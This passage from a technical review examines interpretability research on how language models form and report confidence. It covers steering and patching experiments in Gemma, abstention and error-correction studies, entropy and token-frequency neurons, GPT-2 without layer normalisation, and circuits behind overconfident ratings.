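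The other pair of competing accounts comes from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, the signal that determines the answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, such as the one Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw published in 2017, confidence draws on a partly independent evaluation of the answer. For a language model, the first-order signal would be its token probabilities. Suppose the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A first-order system would report 80%. Now suppose a separate check gives a result that is eight times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. If the check and the first signal are independent given whether the answer is right, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and a second-order system would report about 33%.

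Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always gives its highest confidence to the answer it chose. This is true when there are two options, since the chosen one must have a probability of at least 0.5. With four options, the chosen answer might have a probability of only 0.4. A first-order system could then correctly report that this answer is probably wrong, though it still couldn't give a different answer higher confidence.

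The two distinctions are independent. A model could store a summary of its token probabilities (first-order) or evaluate its answer only when asked (second-order). If stated confidence is first-order, token probabilities should account for most of its variation, and changing the internal states that produced the answer should change the stated confidence.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Gemma answered 77.4% of the trivia questions correctly. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.12.

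Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from 50 correct answers, 25 that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Because all the answers were correct, the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the vector, or its opposite, at one position and one layer at a time.

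Steering changed the ratings most in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 when applied at the post-answer position, and in layers 30 to 35 when applied at the report position. This order is as expected if the model stores a rating at the first position and retrieves it at the second. Steering had no effect at the control position, the token right after the post-answer position. It also worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers set that position aside because it carries the answer as well as any rating of it.

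To rule out general disruption, Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions kept activations within the natural range, but their table contradicts this for the stronger of the two steering strengths. At that strength, the steered activations had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of pairs of ordinary activations at the same position had a similarity of at least 0.998. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because steering moved the activations at the control position about as far without affecting the ratings.

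For the patching experiment, the researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer, and measured

recovery = (patched confidence − corrupted confidence) / (original confidence − corrupted confidence)

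Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control position. If the average rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the report position in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model's output is computed from that position.

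The ablation experiment replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. At the post-answer position, this partly disrupted the ratings, and the effect again peaked at layer 25. These partial effects could mean that a stored rating is one of several influences on the report. They could also mean that the signal is spread over so many layers that changing one leaves most of it intact.

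### Swapping activations between questions

A patched activation might restore confidence because it contains a copy of the answer, which later layers evaluate when the model is asked for a rating. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved post-answer activations from one question to another. Moving activations from a question with a low confidence rating to one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. The difference peaked at layer 26 and was absent at the control position.

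If the activations carried only the content of an answer, moving them to an unrelated question should have caused similar confusion whatever the donor's rating. The swap is therefore good evidence that the post-answer position carries something that later processing uses as a degree of confidence. This meets Walker and colleagues' criterion of functionality.

Specificity is less certain because the researchers matched the donor and recipient questions for length, but not for topic or familiarity. If the model rates answers about medieval saints low because the topic is obscure, a swap could transfer the information that the topic is obscure and lower the rating of an answer about a film star. A stricter test would use donors on the same topic with different ratings, or questions that are hard for different reasons, as the source-invariance test of Lippl and colleagues requires.

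### Blocking attention

If the model stores its confidence at the post-answer position, the signal must have a route from there to the report position. Kumaran and colleagues blocked possible routes by setting the attention weights between two positions to zero. With the ten-rating prompt, they stopped the report position from attending to the question and the answer in every layer. About 10% of the reports changed, no more than when they blocked attention to the control token. The model therefore doesn't compute the rating by attending to the answer again from the report position. But blocking attention from the report position to the post-answer position had no effect either.

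The researchers suspected that the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between were relaying the signal. They wrote a much shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and repeated the test on 500 questions, blocking 12 consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the direct route from the post-answer position to the report now changed about 21% of the reports, compared with about 10% for the control, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the post-answer position from reading the answer changed about 20%, with a peak at layers 22 to 28. The signal seems to pass from the answer to the post-answer position and then to the report. However, blocking the direct route changed only about 11 percentage points more of the reports than the control did, and nearly four in five reports stayed the same.

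In the longer prompt, the instruction tokens come after the request and can also attend to the answer, so they could rate it on request and pass the result to the report position. Blocking only the report position's attention to the answer wouldn't reveal this. A further test with that prompt gives some idea of how much it matters. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of the reports changed. When only the post-answer position could, 40% changed. By this measure, access from that position reduced the changes by 30 percentage points, a substantial share of the original 70 but less than half. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one, but this test doesn't establish that it is dominant.

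They also conclude that the model rates its answers automatically as it produces them. Their measurements come from a second run, in which the model reads an answer it gave earlier. They argue that this makes no difference because a transformer always computes the same activations after the same text, but the text before the answer differed between the two runs. The first prompt began with the instructions about confidence, while the second began by introducing an answer the model had given earlier. That opening might be enough to make the model evaluate the answer before it is asked for a rating. Testing an ordinary conversation, in which nothing before the answer hints at evaluation, would show whether the rating is automatic.

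### Stated confidence and token probability

A stored rating could still be just a summary of token probabilities. To test this, the researchers calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. In a regression, the six measures together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Layer 40 activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38%.

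Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of about 75% for the same position. Part of the discrepancy is a matter of definition, because the 38% counts only what the activations add:

unique share = share explained by activations and measures together − share explained by the measures alone

The activations and the six measures together therefore explained about 48%. That still doesn't fit the 75% for the activations alone, since adding the six measures shouldn't make the prediction much worse. A likely reason is that the analyses, which both used ridge regression, limited overfitting differently by setting different penalties on large weights. The first fixed the penalty strength at 1, which is light for a model with 5,376 activation values per position and only 3,000 questions. The second used whichever penalty worked best at the pre-answer position. The paper doesn't reconcile the figures, but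 if the higher one is right, the six measures miss even more of what the activations contain.

Steering and patching had no effect at the control position, which comes right after the post-answer position, but the same kind of probe could also decode stated confidence there. Decoding alone would have suggested that the two positions play similar roles.

In Gemma, stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.29) with the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. The log-probability predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence ratings. The ratings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two runs, so random variation in them can't explain most of the mismatch between the two measures.

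Steering, patching and ablation at the pre-answer position, which produces the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings, and a probe there explained only about 20% of their variance. Steering at the first answer token, which produces the second one, was also ineffective. These results also suggest that the rating is not a direct readout of the signals that generated the answer, because if it were, at least some of the interventions should have changed it.

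A subtler first-order account, in which the rating tracks the model's total probability for an answer across all its wordings, is harder to exclude. The rating would then match the probability of any single wording poorly but still depend only on the distribution that generated the answer. The six measures also ignore the probabilities of rival answers. The prompt asked for concise answers, which reduces the variety of wordings but doesn't remove it. A fairer test would sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and check whether the post-answer activations add any information beyond the probabilities of those groups.

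### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

A confidence rating that a model gives only when asked might not affect its other behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined abstention, where a model declines to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a set of difficult factual questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. The models first had to answer, but later they could choose a fifth option, to abstain.

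The researchers used the calibrated token probability of the chosen option as their main measure of confidence. To calibrate it, they divided the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, and chose the constant so that the probabilities matched the model's accuracy on other questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which would lower the top probability from 0.67 to 0.42 if the logits were 2, 1 and 0.

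GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated confidence, measured before abstention was an option, predicted which questions it would abstain on. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of either the question's difficulty or its topic and wording. According to the fitted curve, the model abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%.

Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated token probability. It did so despite being worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.3 to 0.4. Since stated confidence also predicts a different behaviour in a different prompt, what it adds to token probability isn't just noise from the wording of the rating prompt.

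To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt, where it either answers or abstains. Across layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

The effect is large, but it's not clear that the vector carried confidence in particular. The researchers built it from questions on which the model strongly or weakly preferred its best answer to abstaining, so it might simply push the model towards or away from the token for "abstain". They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible causal routes, to argue against a change in policy as the main cause. It attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But they defined the shift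 in confidence as

change in the highest probability of a real option − change in the probability of abstaining

Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the probability of abstaining exceeds the highest probability of a real option. The supposed cause is the change in the difference between these two probabilities, and that difference determines whether Gemma abstains. A strong link between the supposed cause and abstention is therefore almost guaranteed, and would appear even if the vector only favoured one output token over the others.

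In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold T at which a model with confidence C abstained half the time was roughly

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, T was about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%. Both the instruction and the model's confidence clearly mattered, but the model abstained far more readily than it was told to. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked.

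Kumaran and colleagues present their two stages, forming a confidence and comparing it with a threshold, as a computational-level account. In Marr's sense, the account goes beyond the computational level, because it describes steps as well as a problem. The behavioural data fit those steps, but they would also fit a network that learned to map questions directly to abstentions, like Koblinger and colleagues' third kind of system.

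### The pre-answer position in the two studies

The abstention study seems to contradict the first study. In the first study's trivia experiments, the pre-answer position held little information about stated confidence, and interventions there didn't change it. In the abstention study, Gemma's activations at that position explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. The activations predicted each measure much better than the other measure did, and adding the other measure didn't noticeably improve the prediction. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the pre-answer position holds a rich representation of confidence, and that both measures are partial readouts of it.

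The tasks differ in what the model has read by the pre-answer position, which explains much of the conflict. In the trivia task, no answer exists yet at that position, whereas in the multiple-choice task the model has already read the options and can compare them with the question before it commits to one. In a control that supports this explanation, activations at the last token of the question, before the options appear, explained almost none of the variance in either measure. The relevant condition may be that the model has a candidate answer to evaluate, which it has before answering in the multiple-choice task but only after answering in the trivia task.

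The position also serves a different function in each task. In the abstention study, the model produces the measured decision at this position, so it resembles the report position in the trivia experiments. Steering also worked at similar depths in the two studies (layer 31 in one, layers 30 to 35 in the other). In the trivia experiments, the model produced its rating many tokens later and could draw on the post-answer position instead.

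The causal results don't conflict either, because they concern different outputs. Steering the pre-answer position changed abstention in one study but didn't change stated confidence in the other. The abstention study collected stated confidence in a separate run, so the 39% is a correlation between activations in one run and a rating in another, and doesn't show that the rating depends on those activations. To test this, researchers could steer the pre-answer position in a multiple-choice task, keep the chosen answer fixed, and see whether the later rating changes. If the rating changed, the claim that stated confidence depends on a post-answer evaluation would hold only for questions without listed options.

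### Detecting and correcting errors

The clearest advantage of a second-order system is that it can reject an answer it has already given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a new answer. The model accepted about 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

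Among the model's wrong answers, mean token log-probability predicted which ones the model rejected no better than chance (AUC 0.48), while the confidence it had stated earlier predicted rejection with an AUC of 0.74. This result is stronger evidence against a simple first-order account than the regression on stated confidence, because rejection is a separate judgement and the comparison includes only wrong answers.

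A probe on the post-answer activations did better still, with an AUC of 0.96 among wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the model's internal evaluation is richer than the confidence it reports. But the comparison favours the probe, because it read activations from the same run that produced the verdict, whereas the stated confidence came from an earlier run with a different prompt. The high AUC shows that the verdict was largely settled before the model reached the request for it.

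Patching had a larger effect on error detection than on stated confidence. The researchers measured error detection by d′, which is 0 when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. Replacing the answer's input vectors with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring neighbouring positions from which a probe could read the verdict recovered none of it.

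Ablating the post-answer position by itself, on the other hand, had no effect at any layer. The last answer token seems to carry the same information:

| Position ablated at layer 27 | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.2 |
| Post-answer position | about 1.1 |
| Last answer token | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

The post-answer position can therefore support error detection without being necessary for it. The patching result is also ambiguous, because the restored activations may carry the answer itself, which later layers could then evaluate from scratch. The swap experiment addressed this possibility for stated confidence, but this study reports no swaps.

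When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The post-answer probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61 on 856 changed answers. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. That AUC is low for such a strong claim, although it was higher for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.68) and for a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.86).

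The corrections raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers argue that this gain requires an evaluation that weighs the alternatives differently, because the model always picked its most probable token the first time. But the most probable token may not begin the most probable answer. If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.4, divided equally between "New York" and "New Delhi", and gives "London" 0.35, it will start with "New" and produce an answer with a probability of 0.2, although "London" is more probable. A model could correct such a mistake by using the original distribution more carefully. The second answers also often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, and that alone could have improved them.

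The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the share that were correct, to check whether the probe was merely detecting easy questions. The probe still helped to predict which answers the model would change. But the relevant quantity for a first-order account is the share of samples that agree with the model's own answer. If 12 of the 20 samples are "Sydney" and 5 are "Canberra", the share of correct answers is 0.25, but the model's probability for its answer of "Sydney" is about 0.6. The researchers didn't test whether that probability predicts rejection.

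The evaluation is also far from independent of the process that produced the answer, since Gemma accepted about two-thirds of its own errors. On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because many of GPT-4o's wrong answers were to questions that Gemma could answer. But a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend both to give that answer and to accept it, and rereading the answer can't supply the missing fact.

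### Other models and other prompts

The main results on stated confidence also held in Gemma when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and when the questions came from mathematics or MMLU. Steering had weaker effects in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Gemma, but the pattern across positions was similar. The error detection results also held in Qwen, where ablating the post-answer position alone again had no effect.

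Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. Patching and swapping activations at the position after its answer changed its stated confidence, but ablation there did not. Probes could also decode its confidence from the reasoning, and did so better towards the end. The last reasoning token held about as much information as the post-answer position. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model's stated confidence draws directly on the reasoning when the post-answer signal is missing. The model rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to study.

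In all the other experiments on activations, the models had to answer briefly and without reasoning. That makes the signal easier to trace, but many people now use models that reason first, and Magistral is the only such model in the three studies. The same group ran all three studies, mostly on one model. They kept the wording fixed within each format of the confidence prompt, so they don't know whether paraphrasing the prompt, or telling the model to sound confident, would change the stored signal or only how the model reports it.

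The interventions also act on whole positions and layers, so they don't identify which attention heads carry the signal to the report, or connect the signal to the neurons near the output that scale the model's token probabilities. The evidence therefore supports a partial algorithm more firmly than any account of the components that carry it out. In this algorithm, the model evaluates an answer before anyone asks how confident it is, and uses the result later.

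## Neurons and circuits that set a model's confidence

The Gemma experiments changed whole layers at a text position, while other studies have traced changes in certainty to single neurons or small groups of components. A neuron in a transformer is one unit of a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A component that changes how certain a model appears might carry an estimate of uncertainty, or it might adjust the output in response to something else.

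### Entropy neurons

In 2023, Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov described neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had unusually large output weights but hardly affected the logits directly. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they lower the loss. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named these cells entropy neurons and suggested that they flatten the output distribution, much as a higher temperature does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they do this.

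The explanation depends on layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the residual stream left out. GPT-2 applies it before each block and once more before the output matrix:

normalised state = (state − mean) / standard deviation × learned scale + learned shift

The mean and standard deviation are those of the numbers in the state vector, of which GPT-2 Small has 768. The output matrix turns the normalised state into 50,257 logits, but it responds to some directions much more than others. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions that it nearly ignores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. Their effect then follows in three steps:

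1. The neuron adds a long vector along the ignored directions. Without normalisation, the logits would barely change.
2. The added vector makes the whole state longer, which raises its standard deviation.
3. Normalisation divides the whole state by this larger number, including the part that the output matrix reads, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Suppose the part that the output matrix reads has a length of 1 and produces logits of 2 and 0 for two tokens. A neuron now adds a vector of length 1.73 at a right angle to it. The new length is √(1² + 1.73²) = 2, so normalisation halves the logits:

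| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| Neuron active | 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.84 bits |

Shrinking all the logits towards zero by the same factor leaves the same token ranked first. GPT-2 adds a learned shift after the division, so its logits shrink towards a fixed set of values instead, and the ranking can occasionally change. Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating the entropy neurons in the final layer of Meta's LLaMA2 7B changed the output's entropy but had little effect on which token ranked first.

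Such a neuron could be useful because it can lower the average log loss. In the example, flattening the distribution raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.45 bits when the top token is right, and lowers it from 3.07 to 1.90 bits when the other token is right. Flattening therefore lowers the average loss if the top token is right less than about 81% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues saw this trade-off in neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and limited the loss on confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

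### Direct effects and effects through normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, ignoring the direction of the change. This is the total effect. They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value, so that the neuron could act only directly on the logits. The share of the effect that goes through normalisation is

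1 − direct effect / total effect

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, the share is 80%.

One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the divisor did not significantly change the random neurons' effect on the loss, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that depended on the divisor was around 80% in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but around 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

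The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that more activity raises entropy. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that lowers entropy, and cases in which raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered it too. Both are possible because a neuron can shorten the state as well as lengthen it. If the state already extends 1.73 along an ignored direction, a neuron that adds 1.73 in the opposite direction halves the state's length and doubles the logits.

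### What activates an entropy neuron

These ablations show that entropy neurons regulate output. Whether they also represent uncertainty depends on what activates them, which Stolfo and colleagues examined using repeated text. They took 100 passages of web text, each 100 tokens long, and repeated each one to make a 200-token sequence. GPT-2 Small predicts the second half with low loss and low entropy because it can copy from the first half. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it.

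Neuron 2378 became more active in the second half. When the researchers stopped its activation from rising above its first-half average, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence in the copied text. They then disabled induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the sequence. Disabling one head considerably reduced the neuron's activity, and also disabling two others brought it close to its first-half level.

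In this setting, the neuron is most active when the model is least uncertain. It responds to repetition, or to the high confidence that repetition produces, and counteracts that confidence. Like the unit that tracked contrast, it is therefore a poor candidate for a representation of uncertainty. A neuron could still carry a different quantity, an estimate of how overconfident the model would otherwise be. Researchers could test for this by comparing texts that make the model equally overconfident for different reasons.

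The results rule out one simple algorithm for these models, in which each component affects the output only by raising or lowering particular logits. Common methods for tracing a prediction to its components assume this algorithm and would miss most of what an entropy neuron does. The experiments don't show how a model produces a stated confidence, because the models only predicted text. An entropy neuron active where a model states its confidence would make the choice between "90" and "20" more random, which isn't the same as lowering the model's confidence in its answer.

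### Token-frequency neurons

A predictor with no information about the context minimises its log loss by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M approximates this behaviour, with its output closer to the token frequencies when its entropy is higher. They adapted their earlier approach to find final-layer neurons that control this distance. They compared the total effect of ablating a neuron with the effect when they held fixed the part of the logits that lies along the log frequencies. They called the neurons that stood out in this comparison token-frequency neurons.

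Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons act directly on the logits, adding a fixed pattern that favours common tokens or rare ones. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, and the pattern is the logs of these frequencies minus their mean, which gives 0.69 and −0.69. If the model gives the rare token a logit of 2 and the common one 0, the rare token's probability is 0.88. Adding the pattern once reduces this to 0.65, and adding it twice reduces it to 0.32, so the common token now ranks first. But if the model already favours the common token by 2, adding the pattern once raises that token's probability from 0.88 to 0.97. The same neuron can therefore make one prediction less certain and another more certain.

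One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brings the output closer to the token frequencies because, as Stolfo and colleagues explain, the model tends to overpredict common tokens. For example, if a common token has a frequency of 0.8 and the model gives it a probability of 0.97, suppressing it moves the output closer to 0.8.

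Token-frequency neurons also regulate the model's output, but the experiments don't establish that their activity represents ignorance. These neurons are evidence against the idea that a single mechanism at the last stage sets confidence by rescaling every prediction while preserving the ranking of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues expect that other components also regulate confidence, and they acknowledge that entropy and distance from the token frequencies are only rough proxies for it.

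### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation that normalisation divides by with a constant, its average value at the moment of removal, so the divisor no longer depended on the text. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed one normalisation step at a time and continued training in between. As a control, they gave copies of the models the same amount of extra training with normalisation intact.

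The table gives the loss on held-out text of the kind used for the extra training, in natural-log units:

| Model | Original | Extra training, with normalisation | Extra training, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The models without normalisation did slightly worse than the controls, and further training didn't close the gap. On filtered text from the Pile, another collection, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version of each model.

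Certainty changed more than the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so the model became more confident, but without a matching gain in accuracy. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from what was probably 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the original value as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium and replaced their activations with averages. This raised the loss in the original model, had a much smaller effect in the control, and had no effect in the model without normalisation. The researchers describe the neurons in that last model as inactive, but the ablation shows only that the neurons' activity no longer affects the loss. The neurons may still respond to the text and write along directions that the output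 matrix maps to nearly zero.

Whether the neurons' function survived depends on how broadly it is defined. Most of it survived in the broad sense, since the models still predict text almost as well and their calibration error of 3.4 percentage points is still small. But these neurons no longer rescale all the logits, and no single final-layer neuron could take over that operation. Without a variable divisor, each neuron adds the same pattern to the logits whatever the prediction is, and only the strength of that pattern varies. Halving the logits of an arbitrary prediction would require several components that read the prediction and write part of its opposite. Other parts of the network may already do some of this, but the experiment didn't test for it.

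The increase in overconfidence doesn't isolate the three neurons' contribution, because the entropy and calibration figures compare the finished model with the original, and part of the change could come from the extra training. Baroni and colleagues also think the increase is too large for the neurons alone to explain. They suggest that attention and feed-forward blocks have to process more variable inputs once normalisation is removed. Measuring calibration in the original model with only the three neurons ablated would give a cleaner estimate of their contribution.

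Normalisation also caps a model's certainty, even if no neuron is regulating it. It fixes the length of the state before the learned scale, which limits how far apart the logits can be. Without normalisation, GPT-2 XL's average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Three of 10,000 sequences caused this increase. They contained characters such as tabs and page breaks that were missing from the extra training text, and the loss on single tokens reached about 5 million, which would be practically impossible with normalisation.

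### Known names and default refusals

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the same features in the original model.

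They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They explain the difference as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
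3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer.

Interventions supported most of this. When the researchers boosted the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to push the features far above their normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

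The known-entity features track familiarity with a name, which is a useful but imperfect guide to whether the model can answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's contributors, the known-answer features were inactive and the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

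The Karpathy case seems to meet Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, since later processing proceeded as if the model could answer the question when it couldn't. So the known-answer features plausibly both represent something and regulate output. They may represent something closer to "I have information about this" than to a degree of uncertainty. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by asking the model easy and hard questions about the same famous person, and checking whether the features activate differently on questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong.

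The "can't answer" features are even less clearly about the model's own uncertainty. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, describes a related "I don't know" feature that became more active when the model was playing a child, even though the model normally knew the answer to the question. The feature therefore depends on what the character should say as well as what the model knows, so using it to measure the model's confidence would give wrong results whenever the model was playing a character.

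The circuit traced for the Batkin and Jordan prompts is evidence against an algorithm that answers by default and declines only when it detects doubt. The Karpathy error also makes it unlikely that the model reliably checks a candidate answer before suppressing a refusal. Neither result rules out such a check in other cases, because the traced circuit is incomplete.

### Components behind overconfident ratings

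Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make models give high ratings to wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The questions came from MMLU and two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. To measure the tendency towards high ratings before the model produced one, they used

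average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

Each wrong answer was paired with a second prompt that was identical except that it contained the correct answer. On PopQA, the resulting change in the logit difference correlated with the change in the actual rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. One weakness of this measure is that an entropy neuron that halved all the logits would also halve the difference, without changing which rating ranked first.

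The researchers focused on wrong answers that the models rated highly and where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this difference. Qwen has about 528,000 connections and Llama about 693,000. Keeping only the top 3,000 preserved at least 70% of the effect, and the share levelled off above 85% as more connections were kept. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the logit difference on PopQA and NQOpen. In Qwen, the most important components were feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, they were two attention heads in the middle layers and several feed-forward blocks, mostly in later layers. At least eight of the top ten components were the same across datasets.

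Zhao and colleagues then replaced the output of each top component at the last position with its output from the prompt containing the correct answer. Several high-ranking early blocks in Llama had no effect when replaced alone. For Qwen on PopQA, the separate effects of the top ten components added up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten at once reduced the logit difference by only 8.5, out of a total of about 10. The components must therefore share pathways, for instance because one block feeds another, so the overconfidence can't be divided into a percentage for each component.

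Interventions on the same ten components also changed calibration across all the PopQA questions, including those that the models had answered correctly. The researchers tried mean ablation, and steering that subtracted a fraction of an overconfidence vector. The Brier score in this table is the average squared gap between the rating (as a probability) and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

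| Intervention | Qwen calibration error | Qwen Brier score | Llama calibration error | Llama Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

These are large improvements, but anything that lowers all of a model's confidence ratings will improve its calibration if the model is usually wrong. At a strength of 0.8, both of Qwen's scores are 0.170. A model that was right 17% of the time and rated every answer at 0 would get the same scores. On MMLU, where multiple choice makes correct answers more likely, the best interventions reduced calibration error by only about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

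Llama's low calibration error after mean ablation, 0.018, may also overstate how informative its ratings were. A model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer at 20% would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost the same as the ablated Llama's. Moderate steering gave Llama a worse calibration error but a better Brier score, so its ratings probably distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than after ablation. The components that raise ratings overall also seem to carry some useful information about individual answers.

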